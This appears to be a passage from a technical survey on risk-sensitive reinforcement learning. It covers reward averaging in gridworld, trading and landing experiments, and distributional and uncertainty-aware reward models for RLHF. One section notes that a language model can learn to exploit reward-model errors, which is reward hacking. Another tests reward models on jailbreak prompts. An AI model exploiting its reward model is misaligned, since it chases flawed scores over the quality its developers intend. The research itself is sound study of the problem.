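Ma and Yu ran 50 simulations of their endless version of the shop, each 1,000 steps long, with γ = 0.95. Stopping there makes no practical difference, because discounting shrinks every later reward by a factor of more than 10²².

A normal curve matched the simulated returns more closely when its variance came from the state-augmentation transformation than when it came from averaged rewards. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest error a curve makes in the probability of a return below any threshold, was about 0.012 with the transformation and 0.145 with averaged rewards.

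The 0.012 is useful in itself, because Ma and Yu had no central limit theorem for discounted sums to justify a normal curve. The first few rewards always carry much of the weight, so a long run doesn't average them out. The simulation shows that a normal curve is still a good approximation for this shop.

Ma and Yu describe the policy as restocking to two units every period, but their results fit a different policy better. Restocking every period gives a mean return of 38 and the variances calculated earlier, 145.3 (true) and 50.9 (simplified). Normal curves with these variances differ by at most 0.124, but the reported errors against the simulation, 0.012 for one curve and 0.145 for the other, require a gap of at least 0.133. Ordering two units only when the shelf is empty gives a mean of 55.9, variances of 105.5 and 31.7, and a largest gap of 0.141, which is consistent with both errors.

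Under this second policy, the chance of a return below 48.6 is about 24% according to the normal approximation. With averaged rewards, it is less than 10%.

### Wrong probabilities and lost performance

Ma and Yu tried every deterministic policy to find the error of up to 0.150 in the best achievable probabilities. They did not measure how well an owner would do after choosing a policy this way.

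The shop is small enough to work this out. An owner who starts with an empty shelf and bases orders only on the current stock has five different plans. If the owner orders nothing when the shelf is empty, it stays empty, so all plans that start this way are equivalent.

| Order when empty | Order with one unit left | Mean return | True variance | Simplified variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 55.9 | 105.5 | 31.7 |
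| 2 | 1 | 38.0 | 145.3 | 50.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 43.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 19.8 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first plan has by far the highest mean. According to the normal curves, it is also the best choice for every threshold where the result is not nearly certain, with both the true and the averaged rewards. The owner therefore chooses correctly, even though the predicted probability can be wrong by about 0.14.

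This conclusion reverses if the owner instead maximizes the mean minus half the variance, which can be calculated without a normal approximation. With the true rewards, the third plan is best and scores 13.6, while the first scores 3.2. With averaged rewards, the first plan appears to score 40.1 and the third about 2. The owner would therefore choose the first plan, whose true score is 10.4 lower than the third's.

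Averaging the rewards makes the variance too low for the plans that order two units and too high for those that order one. Under the third plan, a missed sale costs 8 today but leaves a unit worth 4.75 tomorrow, after discounting, so the true difference between a sale and no sale is 3.25. Averaging removes the 8 and keeps the 4.75, which makes the safer plan look riskier than it is.

### Simulations of a two-state process

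In their companion study, Ma and Yu simulated a process with two states and a policy that sometimes chooses at random between two actions. Their simplified version averages the rewards and also merges the actions. They ran 50 groups of 1,000 runs, each 1,000 steps long, and calculated the mean minus k standard deviations for values of k between −3 and 3. The transformation gave results close to the simulated ones, but averaging the rewards did not. Since averaging preserves the mean, the error from averaging is k times the difference between the standard deviations with and without it, so the error is zero at k = 0 and its size grows linearly as k moves away from zero.

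Ma and Xia (2023), in *Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes and state augmentation transformation*, made a similar comparison for the variance, exponential utility and CVaR of the discounted return. In their numerical experiment, the state augmentation transformation preserved all three measures, but averaging the rewards did not.

Simulation is less reliable when risk aversion is strong. In the two-state study, Ma and Yu estimated exponential utility by averaging exp(βG) over the 1,000 runs in a group. At β = −3, the estimate can be at most ln(1000)/3, or about 2.3, above the lowest return in the group, so it depends heavily on a few bad runs. A disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance per run would be absent from about 90% of the groups. For such cases, an exact recursion or a proof is more reliable than a simulation of this size.

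Ma and Yu did not train a learning agent in either study, so they based their conclusion about Q-learning only on how the algorithm works.

### Planning with learned models

The simulations above use known rewards and transition probabilities. Kastner and colleagues had programs learn a model and then plan with it. They had already proved that a model that matches only expected returns can lead to poor risk-averse choices, and they ran the experiments to test whether this happens in ordinary problems.

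The first set used three gridworlds, which are small maps where an agent moves from cell to cell:

- In four rooms, the agent has a 20% chance of slipping in a random direction. Some cells give a small reward when the move goes as intended and a large penalty when it doesn't.
- In windy cliffs, the agent moves in a random direction a third of the time. It receives 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling off the cliff.
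- In frozen lake, the agent moves as intended only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. It receives 1 at the goal and −1 in a hole, and a run ends after 200 steps if it reaches neither.

For each map, the researchers trained one model to match expected returns and another to match the first two moments of the return, using 1,000 randomly chosen policies. They trained a third by maximum likelihood, choosing the model that makes the observed data most probable. They then planned for CVaR at level 0.5 in each model. They repeated the training with 20 random seeds and measured the results over 1,000 runs for each learned model.

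On all three maps, the policies chosen with the model that matched two moments had a better CVaR than those chosen with the model that matched only the mean. The proofs don't guarantee this improvement, because two moments don't determine CVaR.

In the second set of experiments, on option trading, an agent holds the right to buy a stock at a fixed price and decides when to exercise it. Kastner and colleagues added learned models to a CVaR algorithm by Lim and Malik and trained agents for ten CVaR levels, with ten seeds and only 10,000 interactions each. They generated training prices from a standard random model but tested the agents on real prices of ten Dow Jones stocks from 2016 to 2019.

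Adding the model with richer statistics improved the original algorithm's performance at every level below about 0.8. The model that matched only expected values performed poorly at the low levels, where the agent is most risk-averse. Both models could save data by letting the agent practise on predicted transitions, so Kastner and colleagues attribute the difference in performance to what the models had learned about risk.

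They also added two or six irrelevant dimensions to the trading problem. The advantage over the maximum-likelihood model grew with the number of irrelevant dimensions, because that model used capacity to predict them. In a similar test on the gridworlds, they limited the complexity of the learned transition matrix.

The models in these experiments differ in their learned transitions, so the experiments don't measure the loss from replacing random rewards with their averages. In the trading experiment, the training procedure compares the return statistics of predicted and actual next states, so a model can fail by getting the spread of future prices wrong even if it has every reward right. The experiments bear on reward averaging only indirectly, by supporting the general claim that matching expected values isn't enough for risk-averse planning.

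### Learning agents in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments train agents directly for a risk measure. Moghimi and Ku developed an algorithm for spectral risk measures, with theory that allows random rewards. They tested the algorithm on option trading, trading an asset whose price tends to return to its average, and landing a spacecraft in wind. They compared it with QR-DQN, a common method that learns the distribution of the return but chooses actions by their mean return.

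The table shows some of their results for the last two problems. CVaR here is the average of the worst fifth of returns.

| Method and objective | Trading, mean | Trading, CVaR | Landing, mean | Landing, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, mean | 1.40 | −1.76 | 32.7 | −24.8 |
| Moghimi and Ku, mean | 1.43 | −1.36 | 27.4 | −8.1 |
| Moghimi and Ku, CVaR at 0.2 | 0.56 | −0.21 | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| Moghimi and Ku, half mean and half CVaR | 1.11 | −0.68 | 31.7 | −2.9 |

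In the trading problem, the agent trained for CVaR does much better in its worst outcomes than the agents trained for the mean, but its average return is lower. If averaging the rewards removed all the spread from the returns, an agent trained for CVaR would have the same objective as one trained for the mean, and its CVaR would be around −1.4 or worse instead of −0.21. The experiment doesn't show how much of the spread averaging would remove.

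In the landing problem, however, the agent trained for CVaR had a worse CVaR than the same algorithm trained for the mean, and the agent with the mixed objective did best. Moghimi and Ku suggest that CVaR ignores the best outcomes and so gives the agent too little information about how to succeed. An agent can therefore perform badly on a risk measure even when it receives the correct rewards. The proofs about averaging do not cover this kind of failure because they assume that the planner finds the best policy for its objective.

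Muni and colleagues tested their 2026 method for CVaR on a gridworld where a robot crosses rough terrain. The penalty is 1 for each step and 10 for craters, and the robot sometimes moves in an unintended direction. They used 5,000 budget values and ten seeds, and ran each policy 10,000 times. At low α, both their planning and their learning algorithm produced policies with a better CVaR than a risk-neutral policy, and the robot entered fewer craters. The two algorithms gave similar results except for α between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes from a short corridor to a longer, safer path.

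Neither paper compares agents trained on actual rewards with agents trained on averaged ones. The experiments on the eight-stage assignment problem described earlier come closer, since they used both deterministic and all-or-nothing rewards. But the results quoted there come from risk-neutral learning, for which averaging doesn't change the best policy.

### What a benchmark can reveal

A benchmark can reveal the effect of averaging only if some reward is still uncertain when the agent acts. Option trading, which Moghimi and Ku describe as commonly used in research on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, usually does not meet this condition. The payoff from exercising an option depends on the current price, which is already part of the state, and holding the option pays nothing until it expires. Nearly all the risk comes from future prices, so averaging the rewards changes little or nothing.

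The crater map has the same limitation. Muni and colleagues define the reward as a fixed function of the state and action, and only the robot's movements are random, so replacing every reward with its average would not change an algorithm's results on this map. These two examples don't show how common fixed rewards are across the field, but they show that an algorithm can do well on a risk benchmark without handling random rewards correctly.

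A minor choice in the program can determine whether a benchmark passes the test. Suppose a move has a 10% chance of taking the robot into a crater. If the program applies the penalty of 10 while the robot is in the crater, the state determines the penalty, so averaging doesn't change it. If the program applies the penalty when the robot enters the crater, averaging replaces a 10% chance of losing 10 with a certain loss of 1. Both versions have the same story and map, and their returns before averaging differ only by one step of discounting.

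In Frozen Lake, the agent receives a reward of −1 when it enters a hole. A move alongside a hole has a one in three chance of this outcome, so its average reward is −⅓. With averaged rewards, an agent that makes four such moves and survives would have a total of −4/3 from those moves, although no actual run can score below −1. Running a planner on this map with averaged rewards could therefore reveal the problem.

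Four rooms is an even better candidate, because Kastner and colleagues set the rewards so that a risk-neutral agent would enter the risky cells and a risk-averse one would avoid them. Suppose a risky move normally gives 1 but has a 20% chance of a slip, which gives −3. The average reward is 0.2, while the true CVaR at level 0.5 is (0.2 × (−3) + 0.3 × 1)/0.5 = −0.6. If a safe route gives 0, a risk-averse agent using this CVaR should take it with the true rewards but would prefer the risky cell with averaged rewards.

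A direct experiment would train the same algorithm twice on such a map, once with the observed rewards and once with their averages for each state and action. It would then score both policies with the actual rewards. If the algorithm keeps a running total of rewards, the averaged version should total the averages, since otherwise the agent would still receive some of the information that averaging removes.

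Small maps are the best place to start because planning on them adds little noise. In the landing problem, the standard deviation of CVaR between seeds was 17.4 for the agent trained for the mean and 14.5 for the agent trained for CVaR. Their average scores differed by only 5.4. Moghimi and Ku used five seeds per agent, but with this much variation, an experiment would need about 70 for a difference of that size to be twice its standard error.

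## Reward models that average human or machine judgments

Training a language model involves a one-step version of the same problem, with no next state. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the reward is a rating that varies with who or what judges the answer. The reward model, the program that guides the training, usually simplifies this reward by giving each answer a single score.

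Averaging ratings is always safe only for objectives that depend on the mean alone. Suppose every judge gives answer A a 7, while 80% of judges give answer B a 10 and the other 20% give it a 0. B has the higher mean, 8 against 7, but at level 0.2 the CVaR is 7 for A and 0 for B. A developer who kept only the means would choose B at every level, whereas with the full ratings B has the higher CVaR only at levels above ⅔.

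Ratings can vary because people disagree, because a single judge is inconsistent, or because the reward model has learned from too little data. Averaging is the right way to handle an inconsistent judge. When people disagree, averaging their ratings is a choice about whose dissatisfaction counts. When the reward model has too little data, whether averaging is appropriate depends on how strongly training optimizes for high scores.

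### Fitting a score to comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people two answers to a prompt and record which one they prefer. They fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to write answers with high scores. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer a to b depends on the difference between the two scores:

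P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The fitting program finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If only A and B are compared and 80% of judges choose B, B's score is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher than A's.

Now suppose that the same 80% rate B at 8 instead of 10. B's mean falls to 6.4, below A's 7, but every comparison has the same result as before, so B still scores 1.39 higher than A. The score therefore may not rank answers by their mean rating. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that no method can always recover the order of the means from comparisons alone, however many there are.

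They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or instructions. When there is hidden context, they show, the Bradley–Terry score ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule based on the average share of comparisons that an option wins. The reason is short. If people compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores satisfy

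Σ_b P(a beats b) = Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b))

for every answer a, where the sums include a's comparison with itself, counted as ½. The right side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer. A higher score therefore goes with a larger left side, which is the Borda count multiplied by the number of answers.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda winner can differ from an option that beats every other one head to head. For example, suppose 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both rivals with 60% of the vote. But B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B has the highest score. The fitted model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. Judges can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely reported that they preferred C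 to B, A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also write the Borda count as an average of percentiles, where each judge's rating of an answer is replaced by its percentile rank among all the ratings that judge would give. Strong feelings therefore carry less weight than they would in a mean of the ratings. In their example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback mostly from high-income students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The assistant stops mentioning the grant, which slightly helps the high-income majority and badly hurts the low-income minority. Giving strong feelings less weight can also be useful, because it limits the influence of a small group with extreme views.

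The score ranks answers by their mean rating if the variation around the mean is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, and if that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. In the opening example the distributions differ, because the judges agree about A and disagree about B.

### Disagreement among people

Such disagreement is common. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined two public datasets in which several people judged the same answers. In HelpSteer2, where people rate helpfulness from 0 to 4, 43% of answers had ratings at least 2 points apart, and 24% had both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, people took opposite sides on 46% of pairs, but their judgments of harmlessness were unanimous in 87% of cases.

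#### Scoring by a low quantile

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that output a distribution of scores. One version assigns each answer a normal distribution, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. Both still learn from comparisons, by matching the chance that a score drawn at random for one answer exceeds one drawn for the other. Risk-averse scoring uses the 0.01-quantile of an answer's distribution, which is VaR at level 0.01.

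They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons are judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The reward model does not see which criterion applied. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and each came with one safe and one harmful answer.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
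| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 0.01-quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, 0.01-quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement on jailbreaks came from scoring answers by a low quantile, which penalizes answers that are good by one standard and bad by the other. When answers were scored by the mean, both distributional models did worse than the ordinary model, so learning a distribution did not help by itself. This result is strong evidence that averaging hid useful information about risk, but the dataset mixed two conflicting instructions, which made such a result more likely. The experiment also tested only the scores and did not train a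 chatbot on them.

#### Can comparisons reveal the spread?

A distributional model has to infer the spread of the ratings from choices. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, examine this problem for normal distributions. If answer a has mean r(a) and standard deviation s(a), then

P(a beats b) = Φ( (r(a) − r(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot fix the scale. A ranking by quantile survives this, because the 0.01-quantile r − 2.33s also doubles. A ranking by mean minus variance may not, because the variance quadruples.

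In practice, the plain normal model was little or no more accurate than the ordinary one. Fang and colleagues trained reward models based on a small Llama model and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test with one preferred answer per item. After training on MultiPref, the ordinary model scored 71.7% and the normal one 73.2%. After training on HelpSteer3, the ordinary model scored 79.4% and the normal one 78.7%. In a normal model trained on HelpSteer2, the estimated means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the spread added little information.

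Their remedy is to add two coarse labels to each answer, one recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and the other whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose 90% of judges put an answer above 4 and 50% put it above 8. The only normal distribution that fits both figures has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of about 3.1.

With these labels, RewardBench accuracy rose to between 78% and 82% after training on MultiPref, and to between 80% and 84% after training on HelpSteer3. On a second benchmark, however, one version trained on MultiPref scored 58.2%, below the ordinary model's 59.3%. When the researchers used the models to pick the best of several answers to each of 500 prompts, lower quantiles led to better choices, as judged by a larger reward model.

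Fang and colleagues produced the labels by applying two cutoffs to a single score from another reward model or from a language model acting as judge. They did not use repeated human ratings, so part of the estimated spread may reflect how hard that score is to predict rather than how much people disagree.

#### When the mean does almost as well

The reward model of Wang, He and colleagues refines random noise, step by step, into a possible score for the answer. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of scores from a distribution that can have several peaks. Using the mean of the 32 scores, the model had an average accuracy of 66.2% over five benchmarks, compared with 62.3% for a single-score model and 64.1% for one that predicts quantiles. Learning a distribution can therefore help even a developer who then averages it.

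A more cautious score, the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, improved the choice among several answers in every setting, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. The estimated distributions were also imperfect. They had several peaks for 63% of the answers on which people were polarized, but also for 38% of those with little disagreement.

However, accuracy benchmarks are a poor test of caution. If a benchmark's correct answers come from the majority, B counts as correct in the opening example, and a risk-averse scorer that chose A to protect the other 20% of people would be marked wrong. Small gains on such benchmarks therefore do not imply that minorities gain little.

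#### The same people or different people

When people disagree about answers, the right choice depends on whether the same people dislike every answer, which can't be determined from the distribution of rewards for a single answer. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 prompts in the style of B. If a different random 20% of users dislikes each answer, a user's total is about 800, with a standard deviation of 40. Nearly everyone then gets more than the 700 they would get from answers like A, so averaging is reasonable. If the same 20% dislikes every answer, those users get a total of 0.

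The ratings of each answer have the same distribution in both cases, so a developer has to record which judge gave which rating to tell them apart. When the same people lose every time, the mean is the right measure only for someone who accepts that the majority's gains make up for those people's losses. If the chatbot's input identifies who is asking, it can give A to some users and B to others instead of giving everyone the same answer.

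### Noise in one judge

If a judge rates a text 6 in the morning and 8 in the afternoon, the variation is measurement error, because the user receives the same text either way. A risk measure applied to this variation would penalize answers for being hard to grade. Averaging the ratings is the right choice here, and with n independent ratings it divides the variance of the error by n.

Averaging judgments takes little computation when the judge is a language model. Before the model writes a score from 1 to 9, it assigns a probability to each number, and a program can read those probabilities directly. The usual method takes the most probable score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared this method with taking the mean of the distribution for four judge models. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, largely because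 taking the most probable score produces many ties.

A risk-averse version, which subtracts a measure of downside spread from each mean, made almost no difference to accuracy. On RewardBench, it raised accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a second test, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy went from 81.5% to 81.4%. When GPT-4o ranked whole lists of answers, the mean and the most probable judgment were about equally accurate, but the mean gave better-calibrated confidence.

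Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first narrowed the distribution of their judgments. It cut the average standard deviation by more than half when GPT-4o scored single answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, scoring without the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean from 72.7% to 79.3%. When the judges compared two answers, the order also affected their judgments. For one set of prompts, combining the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner gave 73.1% accuracy, against 56.7% for choosing a winner in each order and then combining the results. Averaging repeated judgments in a single order would not have removed this bias.

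The spread of a model judge's scores may not reliably indicate how much people disagree. On a 99-point scale, GPT-4o gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 0.036, but each neighbouring number only 0.002. These peaks come from a preference for round numbers. All four judges are far behind current models, which may distribute their scores differently.

### The reward model's own uncertainty

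A reward model's score for an answer can also be uncertain because the training data contained too few similar answers. More data reduces this uncertainty but does not remove disagreement among people. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models' scores for the same answer varied widely.

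A developer who cares only about average quality can in principle use the mean of such scores. The expected reward is linear in the score, so only the mean score matters if the uncertainty is well calibrated. But training favors answers with high scores, and some answers score highly only because the reward model overestimates them. The language model can therefore learn to exploit the reward model's errors, which is a form of reward hacking.

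Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the danger of ignoring uncertainty in reward estimates with three possible answers, the worst of which has the least reliable estimate. In 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, a policy that ignored the uncertainty did worse than random choice 39% of the time, while a policy that allowed for the variance did so 0.15% of the time.

They then trained 80 language models with each method, for several combinations of language model and reward model. Final rewards varied less from run to run with the method that allows for the variance. That may be partly because its models changed less, since it multiplies the penalty for moving away from the starting model by the variance of the score. In some of the experiments, a judge model gave a range on a 100-point scale. A range 30 points wide has a variance of 75, which would make the penalty 75 times as large.

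Other methods lower the score directly. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty during training. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several such rules approximate entropic risk. If k is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, their corrected score is

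−k ln E[exp(−R/k)]

which is the entropic risk with β = −1/k. A large k gives the mean, and a k near 0 gives the lowest score from any reward model, two rules that researchers already used. A third, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, is the small-β approximation from earlier, and it fails in the same way when k is small. Suppose eight out of ten reward models give an answer 10 and two give it 0. At k = 0.5, the entropic risk is 0.80, but the approximation gives −8, below the score from every reward model.

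Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, and their theory does not settle whether the correction should raise or lower the score of uncertain answers. A Bayesian derivation gives k ln E[exp(R/k)], which raises it. The cautious formula, which lowers it, follows only if the developer guards against an adversary who distorts the scores, and tying its strength to k is a simplification, as they acknowledge. They also point out that reward models trained alike can share mistakes, in which case their agreement does not show that a score is right. With only five reward models, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

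Averaging is therefore adequate when training stays close to answers that the reward model scores reliably. When training explores a wider range of answers, the developer has reason to subtract a penalty for uncertainty or to ask a person to judge. When Wang, He and colleagues set aside the 30% of decisions about which their model was least certain, accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 2.8 points in one benchmark and by 4.6 to 7.3 points in another, far more than they gained from cautious scoring.

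### Risk-averse fine-tuning

Some researchers apply CVaR when they train the language model itself. In these methods, the prompt and the model's answer vary, but each answer has a fixed score.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) began with ordinary training and then gradually restricted the updates to the lowest-scoring answers in each batch. One task was to complete film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, GPT-2 trained this way averaged −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary RLHF. The size of this gain is uncertain because each method had three runs, with standard deviations of 0.51 and 0.37. The risk-averse model was also slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. It continued one review, which had called a film awful, by saying that the acting "was fantastic", which gets a high score for tone but makes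 little sense as a review.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compute CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. They trained one model that takes the level α as an input, and it performed almost as well as models trained separately for each level. Their comparison with the earlier method of Chaudhary and colleagues, which fixes α in advance, also shows when caution is worthwhile. The table gives CVaR at two levels for small models trained at α = 0.1 or α = 0.9.

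| Task | CVaR at 0.2, trained at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.2, trained at 0.9 | CVaR at 0.8, trained at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.8, trained at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positive film reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |

Cautious training was clearly better in the worst fifth of answers. At α = 0.8, which is close to the mean, it had a small advantage on the two safety tasks. For film reviews, training close to the mean did better, though the difference of 0.10 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.25 between runs.

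These methods guard against low-scoring answers, but they cannot recover disagreement between judges that averaging has removed from the score. Suppose a model writes A half the time and B half the time, and the reward model gives them their mean ratings of 7 and 8. Risk-averse training then treats A as the bad outcome and pushes the model towards B, which a fifth of people rate at 0. To protect those people, the developer would have to apply CVaR to the judges' ratings and then train the model on the resulting scores of 7 for A and 0 for B.
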